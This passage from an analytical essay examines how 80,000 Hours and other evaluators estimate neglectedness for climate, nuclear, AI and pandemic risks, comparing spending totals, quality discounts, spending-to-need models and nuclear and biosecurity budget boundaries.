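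Grilo replied by quoting more of the old profile, which said that each nuclear power probably spends billions of dollars or more on diplomacy, military work and intelligence aimed at preventing nuclear war. He also noted that his average of about $4 billion was less than 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022. The comparison makes the size of his figure look plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the money reduces risk. Grilo accepted the point about AI, though he guessed that government spending on it was still small after adjusting for quality and would become very significant within years or decades.

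80,000 Hours now supports its $10 billion nuclear estimate with agency budgets, but it gives reasons rather than a calculation for adjusting that to $1 billion for quality. The charity says it is "extremely uncertain" and finds the result reasonable partly because it is close to its figure for pandemics. That is weak support, since the pandemic figure, which comes from Lewis, is also a guess. The charity then divides the $1 billion by a salary of $50,000 to get about 20,000 people working on nuclear risk. But a quality adjustment doesn't change how many people the money pays. Dividing the full $10 billion by the same salary gives 200,000 people, which would lower the staff score from 3.4 to 1.4.

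The three reasons for discounting climate money also vary in quality. Money that would have arrived anyway still cuts emissions, and a wind farm cuts the same amount whether its owner wants profit or a stable climate. Discounting money because it would have arrived anyway brings back the motive test that broad counting was supposed to remove. The argument that the money ignores extreme risks is more relevant, but the 2016 profile itself weakened it by noting that cutting emissions disproportionately reduces the chance of extreme warming, so most climate money was already funding a reasonable strategy against that danger.

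Poor allocation is the best of the three reasons. One participant in the Alphabet discussion argued that an aid budget that spent 99.9% of its money digging holes and filling them in would leave nearly all the useful work undone. The commenter who had raised Alphabet's expenses objected that calling a field neglected because it spends badly is highly subjective and hard to turn into a principle. The objection is strongest when an estimator applies the test to only some fields.

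80,000 Hours has applied the three reasons unevenly. In 2016 it applied all of them to climate change, but mainly poor aim and poor allocation to nuclear and biological risk. Its current profile, *Climate change*, puts spending at over $640 billion a year, and the profile's summary applies no discount. The charity doesn't discount the AI money either, although the same doubts could apply. The commenter from the radiology team thought that too much AI safety funding was going to problems that companies already have strong commercial reasons to solve. Cutting the $50 million tenfold in response to that criticism would raise AI's score from 6.6 to 8.6, but first widening the AI total to, say, $2 billion and then cutting it tenfold would lower the score to 5.4.

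The table shows how the published discounts affect each score, reading Lewis's "billions" as anything from $2 billion to $9 billion.

| Risk | Annual spending before discount | Score | Annual spending after discount | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2016 profile | $100–1,000 billion | 0 to −2 | $10–100 billion | 2 to 0 |
| Climate, current profile | $640 billion | −1.6 | No discount | −1.6 |
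| Nuclear | $10 billion | 2 | $1 billion | 4 |
| Biological | $2–9 billion | 3.4 to 2.1 | $1 billion | 4 |
| AI, philanthropy only | $50 million | 6.6 | No discount | 6.6 |

80,000 Hours' uneven discount changes the gaps between the risks' neglectedness scores, whereas a uniform discount would raise every score equally. Nuclear risk currently scores 5.6 points more than climate change. Discounting climate spending tenfold as well would reduce that gap to 3.6. The nuclear discount also reduces AI's lead over nuclear risk, from 4.6 points to 2.6. If the risks were equal in scale and solvability, either change would cross the charity's 4-point threshold for a confident ranking. A weighted total also needs a solvability score to match, and 80,000 Hours describes nuclear risk only as "somewhat tractable".

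The discount matters much less to someone who thinks the risks differ enormously in size. Grilo estimated that extinction from AI in the near term was about 1.7 million times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and that nuclear spending was about 35 times as large as AI spending. Dividing or multiplying the nuclear total by ten would still leave AI far ahead on his figures. The commenter who had called the nuclear figure made up was also fairly convinced that Grilo's basic conclusion would stand. Grilo said he would prefer such discussions to focus less on neglectedness and more on estimates of cost-effectiveness.

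## The case for dropping totals and asking what is still needed

A discounted total still measures what a problem already receives. Some critics would rather know how far spending falls short of what the problem needs. Others want to know whether anyone has funded the best available solution, however much the whole field receives.

### Spending compared with need

In October 2019 an EA Forum contributor proposed a rewrite of the 80,000 Hours climate profile, which had scored climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. The contributor argued that a fixed dollar scale is unfair to problems that need a lot of capital, because $10 billion a year scores 2 even if the problem needs $1 trillion. The United Nations had recently said that the world must increase its efforts three- to five-fold to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the contributor inferred that returns to climate work probably weren't diminishing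 yet. A 2020 follow-up essay compared the low score to telling people not to enlist during a war because the army already has plenty of soldiers.

A spending-to-need ratio divides what the world spends in a year by what it would have to spend. The Climate Policy Initiative, which tracks climate finance, counted $463 billion a year for 2015–16. If "efforts" means money, the world needed $1.4–2.3 trillion a year and was spending 20–33% of that. The critic also used a plan from Project Drawdown, a research group that estimated the cost of 80 climate solutions from 2020 to 2050 at $29.6 trillion. The plan would cost roughly $1 trillion a year, which puts the ratio at 47%, and would avoid about 93% of the emissions expected if annual emissions stayed at their 2018 level.

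The critic reasoned that doubling climate investment would pay for nearly the whole plan, and cautiously raised the solvability score from 4 to 6. The critic first proposed a neglectedness score of 6, then lowered it to 4 after feedback. Together, the final changes add four points, enough to reach 80,000 Hours' threshold for a confident ranking.

The ratio of spending to need doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve. Suppose two equally important problems need $100 million and $1 trillion a year, and each receives a tenth of what it needs, so their ratios are identical. If every dollar within a problem does the same amount of good, an extra $1 million solves 1% of the first problem and 0.0001% of the second.

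Solvability already contains the ratio. If a problem needs *N* dollars a year and receives *R*, and every dollar achieves the same amount, doubling the spending solves a share *R/N* of the problem. Neglectedness is 1/*R*, so the product is:

$$\frac{R}{N} \times \frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{N}$$

Current spending cancels out when the neglectedness and solvability scores are added, so anyone who raises the neglectedness score because *R/N* is low should lower the solvability score by the same amount. On the critic's climate figures, spending of $463 billion gives a neglectedness score of −1.3, and solving 47% of the problem gives a solvability score of 7.3. The sum is 6, the same as in the original profile and four points below the sum the critic proposes. The match with the original is partly a coincidence, because 80,000 Hours started from a discounted total and a lower estimate of solvability.

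The critic's point about returns is stronger. Low spending is a good sign only if returns diminish. If returns are constant, the value of the next dollar doesn't depend on current spending, and if they are increasing, a crowded field may be the better choice. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* thinks most solutions follow an S-shaped curve, because research on energy technology, for example, helps almost nobody until someone can deploy the results at scale. Some work, such as eradicating a disease, also brings most of its benefit when it is complete. However, the need for a three- to five-fold increase doesn't show that climate work has constant returns, because a field can still need much more money after its cheapest opportunities are used up.

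### What a planner would spend on AI

Nobody has costed a plan that would remove AI risk, so a ratio for AI needs another source for its denominator. One option is to ask how much a society should be willing to spend. Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline assumptions are:

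- The risk is 1% without any spending, and it arrives after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, a standard figure in American policy and about 180 times annual consumption per person.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

When the optimal share of GDP is small, it is roughly

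$$\text{share of GDP} \approx \text{WTP} - \frac{1}{\xi T}$$

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value of the lives that mitigation could save, measured in years of GDP. *T* is the number of years of spending, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. After discounting and ten years of ageing, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk gives a WTP of 0.5% × 120, or 0.6. Subtracting 1/(ξ*T*), which is 1/(0.5 × 10) or 0.2, leaves 40% of GDP. That is too large for the approximation to hold, and the exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

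Optimal spending is zero when ξ*T* × WTP is less than 1. The baseline value is 3, but assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% reduces it to 0.3. In the exact version, with the other baseline values unchanged, the cutoff is a risk of about 0.24%. The optimal share then rises quickly, to 8.3% of GDP for a 0.5% risk and 23.2% for a 2% risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average optimal share was 8.1%, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero.

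In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to make a risky AI takeover certain to go well. They assume that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task takes control of major decisions, and that the economy then grows by 5–40% a year. They also assume that extinction reduces welfare to zero and that the planner discounts the future by 0.2–5% a year. They calculate the amount the planner would give up only for a fairly low level of risk aversion. A more cautious planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe.

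With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption each year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk were instead a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by another 1% chance 50 years later, the planner would give up about 25% under the same settings, and more than 10% under every setting Growiec and Prettner tried.

Growiec and Prettner present the 10% result as holding even for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 0.01%. But the calculation assumes a takeover has already happened, and their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. Two successive 1% risks after a takeover add up to about a 2% chance of extinction, some 200 times LeCun's figure. Willingness to pay is roughly proportional to the risk when the risk is small, so a 0.01% risk would justify giving up something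 like 0.1% of consumption. That would still be about $19 billion a year in the United States alone, far more than the $50 million they cite for worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

These sums measure what people would pay to remove a risk, not what removing it would cost. Someone might be willing to pay $10,000 to cure an illness that costs $50 to treat, or one that has no treatment. Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment removes all the risk. Jones allows for ineffective spending, but has to choose the effectiveness parameter, ξ, from a range of 0 to 99% because nobody has measured it. ξ plays much the same role as solvability, so this approach still requires the hardest judgement in the original framework.

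The risk estimate matters just as much, and the published estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from below 0.01% to above 95%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and ignores its incentives to help them. If those incentives were strong, the risk would be lower, and so would the amount worth spending.

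### A ratio for each risk

Jones notes that the same framework could apply to other existential risks, such as asteroids or climate change. Applying it to nuclear war requires a probability and a death toll. 80,000 Hours guesses that there is a one-in-ten chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. This implies an average mortality risk of at least 0.13% a decade, and 0.13% is below the cutoff. If the catastrophe killed half of humanity, the risk would be about 0.67% a decade, and optimal spending would be about 11% of GDP.

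The table compares current spending with these needs, assuming an American GDP of $29 trillion. The pandemic rows use invented probabilities, and the last row assumes a death toll of 0.3%, the same as Covid-19's. The nuclear and pandemic rows also assume that money reduces those risks as effectively as it reduces AI risk in the baseline model.

| Risk | Assumption behind the need | Annual need | Annual spending | Share of need met |
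|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Project Drawdown's plan | $1 trillion | $463 billion | 47% |
| Climate | Five times the current effort | $2.3 trillion | $463 billion | 20% |
| AI | 1% extinction risk in a decade | $4.6 trillion | $50 million | 0.001% |
| AI | 0.1% extinction risk in a decade | $0 | $50 million | No ratio |
| Nuclear | Catastrophe kills half of humanity | $3.3 trillion | $4 billion | 0.1% |
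| Nuclear | Catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | $0 | $4 billion | No ratio |
| Pandemic | One-in-ten chance in a decade of killing a tenth of humanity | $4.6 trillion | $1 billion | 0.02% |
| Pandemic | One-in-ten chance in a decade of a Covid-sized death toll | $0 | $1 billion | No ratio |

The ratios in the climate rows aren't comparable with the others, because the climate rows give the cost of a solution and the other rows give what Americans should be willing to spend. Outside the climate rows, the spending is also worldwide (or nearly so) while the needs are American, so those ratios are too high. A need of zero appears only because all the work is treated as equally promising at the start. If a few early projects were much more effective than the baseline assumes, some spending would be worthwhile even at a low risk.

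Converting the models into dollars also brings back the problem of what to count. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's result to claim that spending is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The post gives 1–8% of American GDP as roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion. At the low end, the claim holds only if current spending is below $290 million a year, which depends on what counts as AI safety spending.

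### Unfunded solutions in crowded problems

A problem can attract a lot of money while one of its best solutions gets almost none. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* therefore proposes counting the money and people devoted to each solution. Its nuclear example is ALLFED, an organisation that researches ways to produce food without sunlight. Soot from a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation, yet little of the money spent on nuclear risk goes to feeding survivors.

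The same essay's climate example, which describes rainforest protection as the work of only a few organisations, shows how easily such a claim can be wrong. A commenter called the description "very wrong empirically" because natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy, and recalled that conservation philanthropy was larger than all climate philanthropy. Counting only groups that protect forests for the climate leaves out those that protect them for wildlife, although the trees store the same carbon. Counting by solution therefore also requires deciding, for each solution, which spending to include.

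There are also far more solutions than problems, and no list of them can be complete because some have not been thought of yet. Another commenter was more suspicious of an unfunded solution in a crowded field than of an unfunded field, because more people have had the chance to consider and reject the solution. Searching for unfunded solutions also costs money. One reader complained that funders in effective altruism tend to reject unfamiliar ideas on intuition, when they could settle the question by paying for a small test.

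### Making any cause look neglected

An estimator can keep narrowing the description of a problem until nobody appears to be working on it, because every solution contains narrower problems. Vaccination is a solution to disease, for example, but distributing vaccines is a problem with its own solutions. One critic of the framework described a single poor person who receives no aid. Helping that person is a cause with no funding, so it counts as infinitely neglected, even if it is just as cost-effective as helping any other poor person. A defender replied that this is an edge case and that economists still use price elasticities, which are also undefined at zero.

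But the distortion begins well before spending reaches zero. A commenter who works in biotechnology described a start-up that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to specific targets. The start-up has almost no competitors if it is classed as an aptamer sensor company, and a great many if it is classed as a seller of laboratory tests. Its customers and its chances of success are the same either way.

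Narrowing a cause doesn't distort its score if the estimator reduces its scale in proportion. Suppose someone divides a problem that receives $1 billion into 100 equal parts. Each part receives $10 million and gains four points for neglectedness, but solving it does a hundredth as much good, so it loses four points for scale. The two changes cancel out. A part deserves a higher score than the whole only if its share of the achievable benefit is larger than its share of the money.

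Asking what is still needed lets donors test a claim of neglect. Founders Pledge found that work on what happens after a first nuclear strike receives at most a thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy, which raises its neglectedness score by about three points. The full increase is justified only if this work could deliver as much benefit as all nuclear philanthropy combined. If it could deliver a tenth of that benefit, it would still deliver three times as much per dollar as the field's average. If it could deliver only a hundredth, it would deliver less per dollar than the average.

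### Totals as a first screen

Defenders of the framework see totals as a quick way to decide where to look first. They treat problems as clusters of solutions that share knowledge and contacts, and think a cluster with a low total probably still contains good opportunities. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argued that clusters are also the right unit for career planning, because someone can prepare for a field over 10 or 20 years, while the best solution within it will probably change. The same commenter agreed that a great solution to a second-tier problem can beat an average solution to a top one, and wanted 1–5% of the people who focus on existential risk to look for neglected climate solutions.

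The screen's value depends on whether problems differ more than the solutions within them. One participant said that giving cash to the world's poorest people does about 100 times as much good as spending it in a rich country, while malaria nets do over 1,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that gain comes from choosing whom to help and one-third from choosing how. Someone else objected that global poverty is hardly neglected, because official aid is nearly $200 billion a year, and that malaria nets and antiretroviral drugs for HIV differ roughly a hundredfold in their expected effects. The reply was that much official aid has political aims. Discounting aid for that reason is another quality adjustment, so even a quick screen can depend on how the estimator discounts the total.

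A critic who wanted to replace the framework with direct estimates of cost-effectiveness agreed that it works when one problem beats another on all three criteria. For close, high-stakes decisions, the critic preferred to argue about what the next project would achieve, such as whether technical research can make AI safer. Comparing AI with climate change would then mean comparing the best unfunded project in each field, using the totals only as a hint about where to look.

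Even a direct estimate of the next dollar's value can depend on current spending. If returns are constant, an error in the total doesn't affect the estimate, but if they are logarithmic, an undercount inflates it as much as it does in the 80,000 Hours formula. Dropping neglectedness as a separate score therefore removes the need for an accurate total only when returns don't diminish, or when someone can judge the next project without working out how much others have done.

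## Whether weapons and non-proliferation budgets count as nuclear risk reduction

Published totals for nuclear risk spending range from about $30 million a year, which covers only philanthropic grants, to $119 billion, which covers the arsenals of all nine nuclear-armed countries. Figures in between cover the budgets of agencies that secure bomb material, monitor nuclear tests and try to stop more countries from building weapons.

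### Grants before and after MacArthur

Most published figures for nuclear philanthropy describe the field either before or after the MacArthur Foundation left it. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Christian Ruhl's 2023 guide for donors at Founders Pledge, put the total before the exit at about $47 million a year. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million a year of that between 2014 and 2020. In 2021 it announced its departure and $30 million in final grants, due to run out in 2023. Without MacArthur's share, $32 million a year remains, a fall of 32%. Ruhl thinks the foundation's late focus on bomb materials was badly timed, because the United States abandoned its nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

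The better-known figures are rounded versions of these two numbers. 80,000 Hours rounds both up, giving a fall from about $50 million to about $35 million and keeping the $15 million difference. Founders Pledge's own summary rounds the $32 million down to $30 million. Todd combined the $50 million starting point with the $30 million end point, which turns a 32% fall into a 40% one.

All the later figures come from subtracting MacArthur's grants, on the assumption that other funders carried on as before, but some did not. According to Todd, the FTX Future Fund had planned to give about $10 million a year before the cryptocurrency company behind it collapsed in 2022, and the grantmakers at Longview Philanthropy, who had expected to work with that money, had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Newer sources of money include Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, which pays for research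 on arms control now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, has expired, and the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which held its second call for proposals in May 2026.

The $32 million is close to an older estimate of $31 million a year for 2010–12, which the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group made and GiveWell cited when it reviewed the field around 2015. MacArthur was still a major funder in 2010–12, so either the field grew a good deal in the following years or the two estimates cover different grants. GiveWell's total also left out most of the income of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit with a budget of $17–18 million that got most of its money from sources other than foundations. If those sources were mainly individual donors, a full count of philanthropy for that period would be about 50% larger.

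The older 80,000 Hours profile put philanthropic spending in 2021 much higher, at $57–190 million. The lower end may depend on when grants are counted. Counting by award date would place all $30 million of MacArthur's final grants in 2021, although the recipients spent the money over several years. Adding that $30 million to the $32.1 million Ruhl uses for that year gives about $62 million.

The upper end probably requires a looser definition of the field, like the one in the Peace and Security Funding Index. The largest entry in the index's "nuclear issues" category is funding for spent-fuel storage from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, then a US government agency. That entry doesn't belong in a count of philanthropy against nuclear war, because it was government money for handling waste.

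Only a small part of the $32 million goes to work on the largest wars. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Grilo found $15.3 million in nuclear grants between 2017 and early 2024, or about $2 million a year, from funders who try to choose causes by expected impact. Nearly half paid for Alan Robock and Brian Toon's research on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. Another $2.9 million went to ALLFED, the food research organisation.

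The $2 million is a minimum. Grilo left out grants from Longview's nuclear fund because Longview didn't publish their size. He also sorted grants by funder, which excludes any work by traditional foundations on avoiding war between the great powers. But the sum is similar to what Founders Pledge's research implies. If work on what happens after a first strike received at most a thirtieth of $47 million, it got no more than about $1.6 million a year.

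### Budgets meant to reduce the danger

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads, has a budget of about $25 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' profile. Weapons modernisation takes $19.8 billion of it, while non-proliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism together get about $2.5 billion. The remaining $2.7 billion presumably includes reactors for navy ships, which the agency also supplies. Around 2015 GiveWell recorded a budget of $12.6 billion, with $1.9 billion for non-proliferation. The budget has since roughly doubled, and the share for non-proliferation has dropped from 15% to 10%, even though the newer figure also covers emergency response and counterterrorism.

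Adding up the budgets whose stated purpose is to reduce nuclear danger gives a dedicated total:

| Budget | Annual sum |
|---|---|
| NNSA non-proliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism | $2.5 billion |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, nuclear safety, security and verification | $225 million (€200 million) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | $125 million |
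| Philanthropy | $32 million |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million |
| US arms control bureau | $8 million |
| Total | $3.9 billion |

The government figures come from 80,000 Hours, which compiled them before New START expired in February 2026. The sums may have changed since. Several include money for other purposes. Much of the atomic energy agency's budget goes to the safety of nuclear power, and the UN office divides its money among nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also works on chemical and biological weapons.

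American agencies account for 90% of the total, mainly because their budgets are public. 80,000 Hours guesses that Russia and China spend less than the United States but wouldn't be surprised if the difference were small. If each spent as much as the two large American entries combined, the total would be about $11 billion, close to 80,000 Hours' guess of $10 billion for all governments. A lower estimate would assume that Russia and China spend the same share of the American level on safety as they do on weapons, which is 14% and 20% respectively on the figures in the next part of this section. The total would then be about $5 billion. Including the missing spending could therefore lower the neglectedness score by 0.2 to 0.9 of a point.

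The total depends heavily on whether non-proliferation spending is counted. Government spending goes mostly to counterterrorism and non-proliferation because all the nuclear-armed states can agree that nobody else should have the bomb. Largely for this reason, 80,000 Hours cut its total to $1 billion. Removing only the National Nuclear Security Administration and Defense Threat Reduction Agency entries would cut the total from $3.9 billion to $400 million and raise the score by two points.

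GiveWell did not focus its review on nuclear terrorism, but it guessed that an attack, particularly in South Asia, could start a nuclear war. The people it consulted generally saw the greatest danger of nuclear conflict in that region, where Pakistan has pledged to answer any Indian attack on its territory with a nuclear bomb. Spending on guards and locks could therefore help to prevent a war between states, which is a reason to count it as nuclear risk reduction. The link from proliferation to war is uncertain. More nuclear-armed countries mean more pairs of enemies that could fight a nuclear war, but Founders Pledge notes that some scholars expect deterrence among several nuclear powers to be more stable than between two.

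Money in this category has also removed weapons from the largest arsenals. The Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 paid to dismantle weapons left over from the Cold War, and GiveWell cites a count of 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines eliminated or dismantled. The warheads were about 15% of those the United States and Russia held when the law passed. Foundation grants, including some from MacArthur, helped bring about the law. Excluding a budget like that from a count of nuclear risk reduction because its label also covers terrorism would be odd.

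A dedicated total counts spending by its stated purpose, so it includes the whole $3.9 billion. Donors may still have opportunities that governments haven't taken. GiveWell found that governments give at most limited support to the work philanthropists fund, such as policy research, advocacy and unofficial talks between rival countries' experts.

### What the nine arsenals cost

*Premeditated* (2026), an annual report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed countries spent $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19% more than in 2024.

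| Country | Spending in 2025 | How ICAN reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $69.2 billion | Congressional funding plus a Pentagon budget request |
| China | $13.5 billion | 4% of estimated military spending |
| United Kingdom | $12.6 billion | Defence accounts, minus submarines without nuclear weapons |
| Russia | $9.5 billion | 2021 estimate, raised by 6% a year |
| France | $7.7 billion | Official budget for deterrence |
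| India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | $6.2 billion | Mostly shares of military or research budgets |

ICAN's figure for the United States combines an appropriation with a budget request. Congress gave the NNSA $20 billion for weapons activities in 2025, slightly more than the $19.8 billion in the 80,000 Hours profile. ICAN adds the $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested to modernise its nuclear forces, which can differ from what the government eventually spends. The request includes the B-21 bomber, which can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, while the French figure leaves out the Rafale, a fighter aircraft that can also carry both.

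China publishes no reliable figure, so ICAN estimates its nuclear spending as a percentage of military spending, using reports published in 2011 and 2020. Any error in that percentage changes the estimate proportionally. For Russia, ICAN used to assume that nuclear weapons took 13% of military spending, but it dropped that method after the invasion of Ukraine because most of the extra money was evidently going to conventional forces. Applying the old percentage to Russia's 2025 military spending of $191 billion would give about $25 billion, instead of ICAN's estimate of $9.5 billion. ICAN chose the method that gave the smaller total, even though it campaigns against nuclear weapons and might be expected to prefer larger ones.

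ICAN's total leaves out missile defence, environmental damage and threat reduction, so it barely overlaps with the dedicated total. Weapons costs will probably keep rising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs for U.S. Nuclear Weapon Programs Continue to Spiral Out of Control* cites an official estimate of nearly $1 trillion over ten years for the American arsenal alone. Supporters reply that the programme is a small part of the Pentagon's budget and cheap by the standards of the 1970s and 1980s.

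### Deterrence, safe custody and the arms race

People who believe in deterrence could count much of the $119 billion as risk reduction. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few countries have acquired one. Founders Pledge thinks today's distribution of weapons may be one of the more stable possibilities, and warns that smaller arsenals could lead planners to target cities, where each bomb would kill more people. Scholars disagree about whether deterrence explains why great powers have not fought each other for so long.

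*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of the DOGE*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits American nuclear guarantees with preventing an invasion of NATO territory and protecting South Korea and Japan. It calls this protection cheap because all American tactical weapons and their delivery systems cost $800 million in 2025. But that is about 1% of ICAN's total for the United States, and the guarantees also rely on long-range missiles and submarines, which cost far more.

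Weapons money spent on better failsafes and more reliable warning systems almost certainly reduces the danger of accidents. In 1961 two nuclear bombs fell out of an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six failsafes on one of them failed. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly suspected that it was false.

Nobody has published what share of the world's weapons budgets goes to this work. France's accounts give a rough indication. ICAN estimates that one contractor earned €394 million in 2025 for command, control and communications across the French arsenal, nearly 6% of the country's nuclear budget. The same share worldwide would be about $7 billion, more than all spending dedicated to nuclear risk reduction. Even this money is hard to classify as risk reduction, because a system that prevents unauthorised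 launches may also make authorised ones faster.

The rest of the modernisation money pays largely for new missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads, and 80,000 Hours calls the effect of this spending on risk unclear. Some new weapons look harmful. For example, a nuclear-armed cruise missile launched from a ship or submarine is hard to tell apart from a conventional one, so an enemy may not know which is coming. 80,000 Hours listed the American decision in early 2023 not to build such a missile as a possible success, but ICAN now reports about $159 million in outstanding contracts for one.

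New weapons can also provoke rivals. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than double its 2020 arsenal, and ICAN now puts the number at 620. Some American experts want the US to double its deployed warheads in response, and 80,000 Hours expects Russia would do the same. James Scouras, a physicist who reviewed the Founders Pledge guide, says that forces large enough to deter either Russia or China alone may be too small to deter both acting together, but that building forces large enough for both could start an arms race among all three. Larger arsenals would also probably make any war deadlier.

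The two sides disagree partly because one is considering the value of existing weapons and the other the value of additional ones. An existing arsenal might prevent war even if the next missile adds nothing. 80,000 Hours thinks a country that can already strike back after an attack gains little extra deterrence from more weapons. A believer in deterrence could reply that neglectedness concerns money already spent, so the old missiles should count. But earlier spending makes the next dollar less valuable only if it paid for things the next dollar could have funded. A donor can't buy a submarine, and existing submarines don't make research on crisis hotlines less useful.

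Large weapons budgets may make grants more valuable. One of Grilo's critics argued that when public money doesn't reduce risk but advocates can influence how governments spend it, philanthropy becomes more attractive as the budget grows. For example, foundations made grants that helped bring about the Nunn–Lugar Act, through which the government paid to dismantle weapons. A broad count that includes weapons money would rate nuclear risk as more crowded in the same cases where grants may be more valuable.

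Research hasn't settled whether weapons spending reduces or increases risk overall. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) discusses how hard it is to determine the effects of risk-reduction policies, using arms cuts as its main example. The same uncertainty applies to arms increases. It is therefore safer to leave the $119 billion out of the broad total and report it separately as possible hazard spending. This gives the money a weight of zero, whereas abolition campaigners would give it a negative weight and many defence officials a positive one.

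### Grilo's $4 billion

Grilo's figure of about $4 billion lies between the philanthropic and weapons totals, but he didn't add up any budgets to reach it. He treated the ends of the older 80,000 Hours range, $1–10 billion a year, as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a curve often used for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, and took its mean:

$$\text{mean} = m \, e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

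Here *m* is the median, $3.16 billion, and σ measures the distribution's spread. These percentiles give a σ of 0.70, so the mean is 1.28 times the median, or $4.04 billion.

The result depends on how the range is interpreted. If 80,000 Hours had meant a 50% chance that the true figure was between $1 billion and $10 billion, σ would be 1.71 and the mean would be $13.6 billion. Neglectedness depends on one divided by total spending, so the mean is also not the best summary. Averaging that quantity over Grilo's own distribution is equivalent to using a total of about $2.5 billion.

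Grilo's $4 billion is close to the $3.9 billion from the budget lines above only by coincidence. Grilo's number is a worldwide guess, discounted for quality, while the $3.9 billion is an undiscounted sum of mostly American budgets. The $4 billion also doesn't support counting weapons money, because 80,000 Hours meant its range to cover spending on preventing nuclear war.

### Nuclear totals under the four boundaries

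| Boundary | Annual total | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | At least $2 million, average for 2017–24 | 9.4 or less | Low. Leaves out Longview's nuclear fund and traditional foundations' work on great-power war. |
| All philanthropy | $32 million, after MacArthur's exit | 7.0 | Moderate. Comes from subtraction and misses changes among other funders since 2023. |
| Dedicated total | $3.9 billion, or $5–11 billion with guesses for Russia and China | 2.8, or 2.6 to 1.9 | Moderate for the listed budgets, low for the world. Includes some work on other threats. |
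| Broad total | $10 billion without weapons budgets, about $130 billion with them | 2.0, or −0.2 | Low. The first sum is a guess by 80,000 Hours, and the second depends on the dispute over deterrence. |

Better data from Russia and China would most improve the dedicated total, which includes neither country. It would change the larger version of the broad total much less. Using ICAN's old method for Russia and doubling its percentage for China would add about $29 billion to that $130 billion total and lower the score by less than 0.2 points.

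## Whether general disease control counts as protection against biological catastrophe

Nearly all biological spending serves more than one aim, which makes it hard to count, as it did for non-proliferation budgets in the nuclear total. Few budgets have as their stated purpose reducing global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation. Vaccine developers, disease trackers and hospital planners mostly prepare for influenza, Ebola or another COVID-19, but some of what they build would also help against something far worse. Annual totals therefore range from about $40 million, for grants aimed at catastrophe, to about $130 billion, for all efforts to prevent or contain outbreaks, a difference of seven points on the neglectedness scale.

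### The 2024 estimate

The $130 billion figure in 80,000 Hours' current problem profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, comes from a 2024 estimate by a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The researcher spent about 40 hours on it, consulted few experts and called the definition of biosecurity loose and arbitrary. That definition covers any effort to prevent disease outbreaks or limit their effects, including influenza vaccines, the response to COVID-19, work on drug-resistant infections and basic research into how germs cause disease.

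The researcher spent most of the 40 hours on foundations. They combined about 20 search terms, such as "bioweapons" and "disease surveillance", with words like "grant" and "trust", looked through the first five to ten pages of Google results for each combination, and found more than 100 foundations. They then set a low and a high figure for each foundation's yearly biosecurity spending and usually took the average. The low figures add up to $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion, with an average of about $1.2 billion.

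Four funders supply more than 80% of that average: the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, $180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). CEPI pays for vaccine development. Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million. The researcher meant to leave out malaria and tuberculosis, but many foundations run a single programme for infectious diseases. Counting those programmes in full may have inflated the total by 20–30%.

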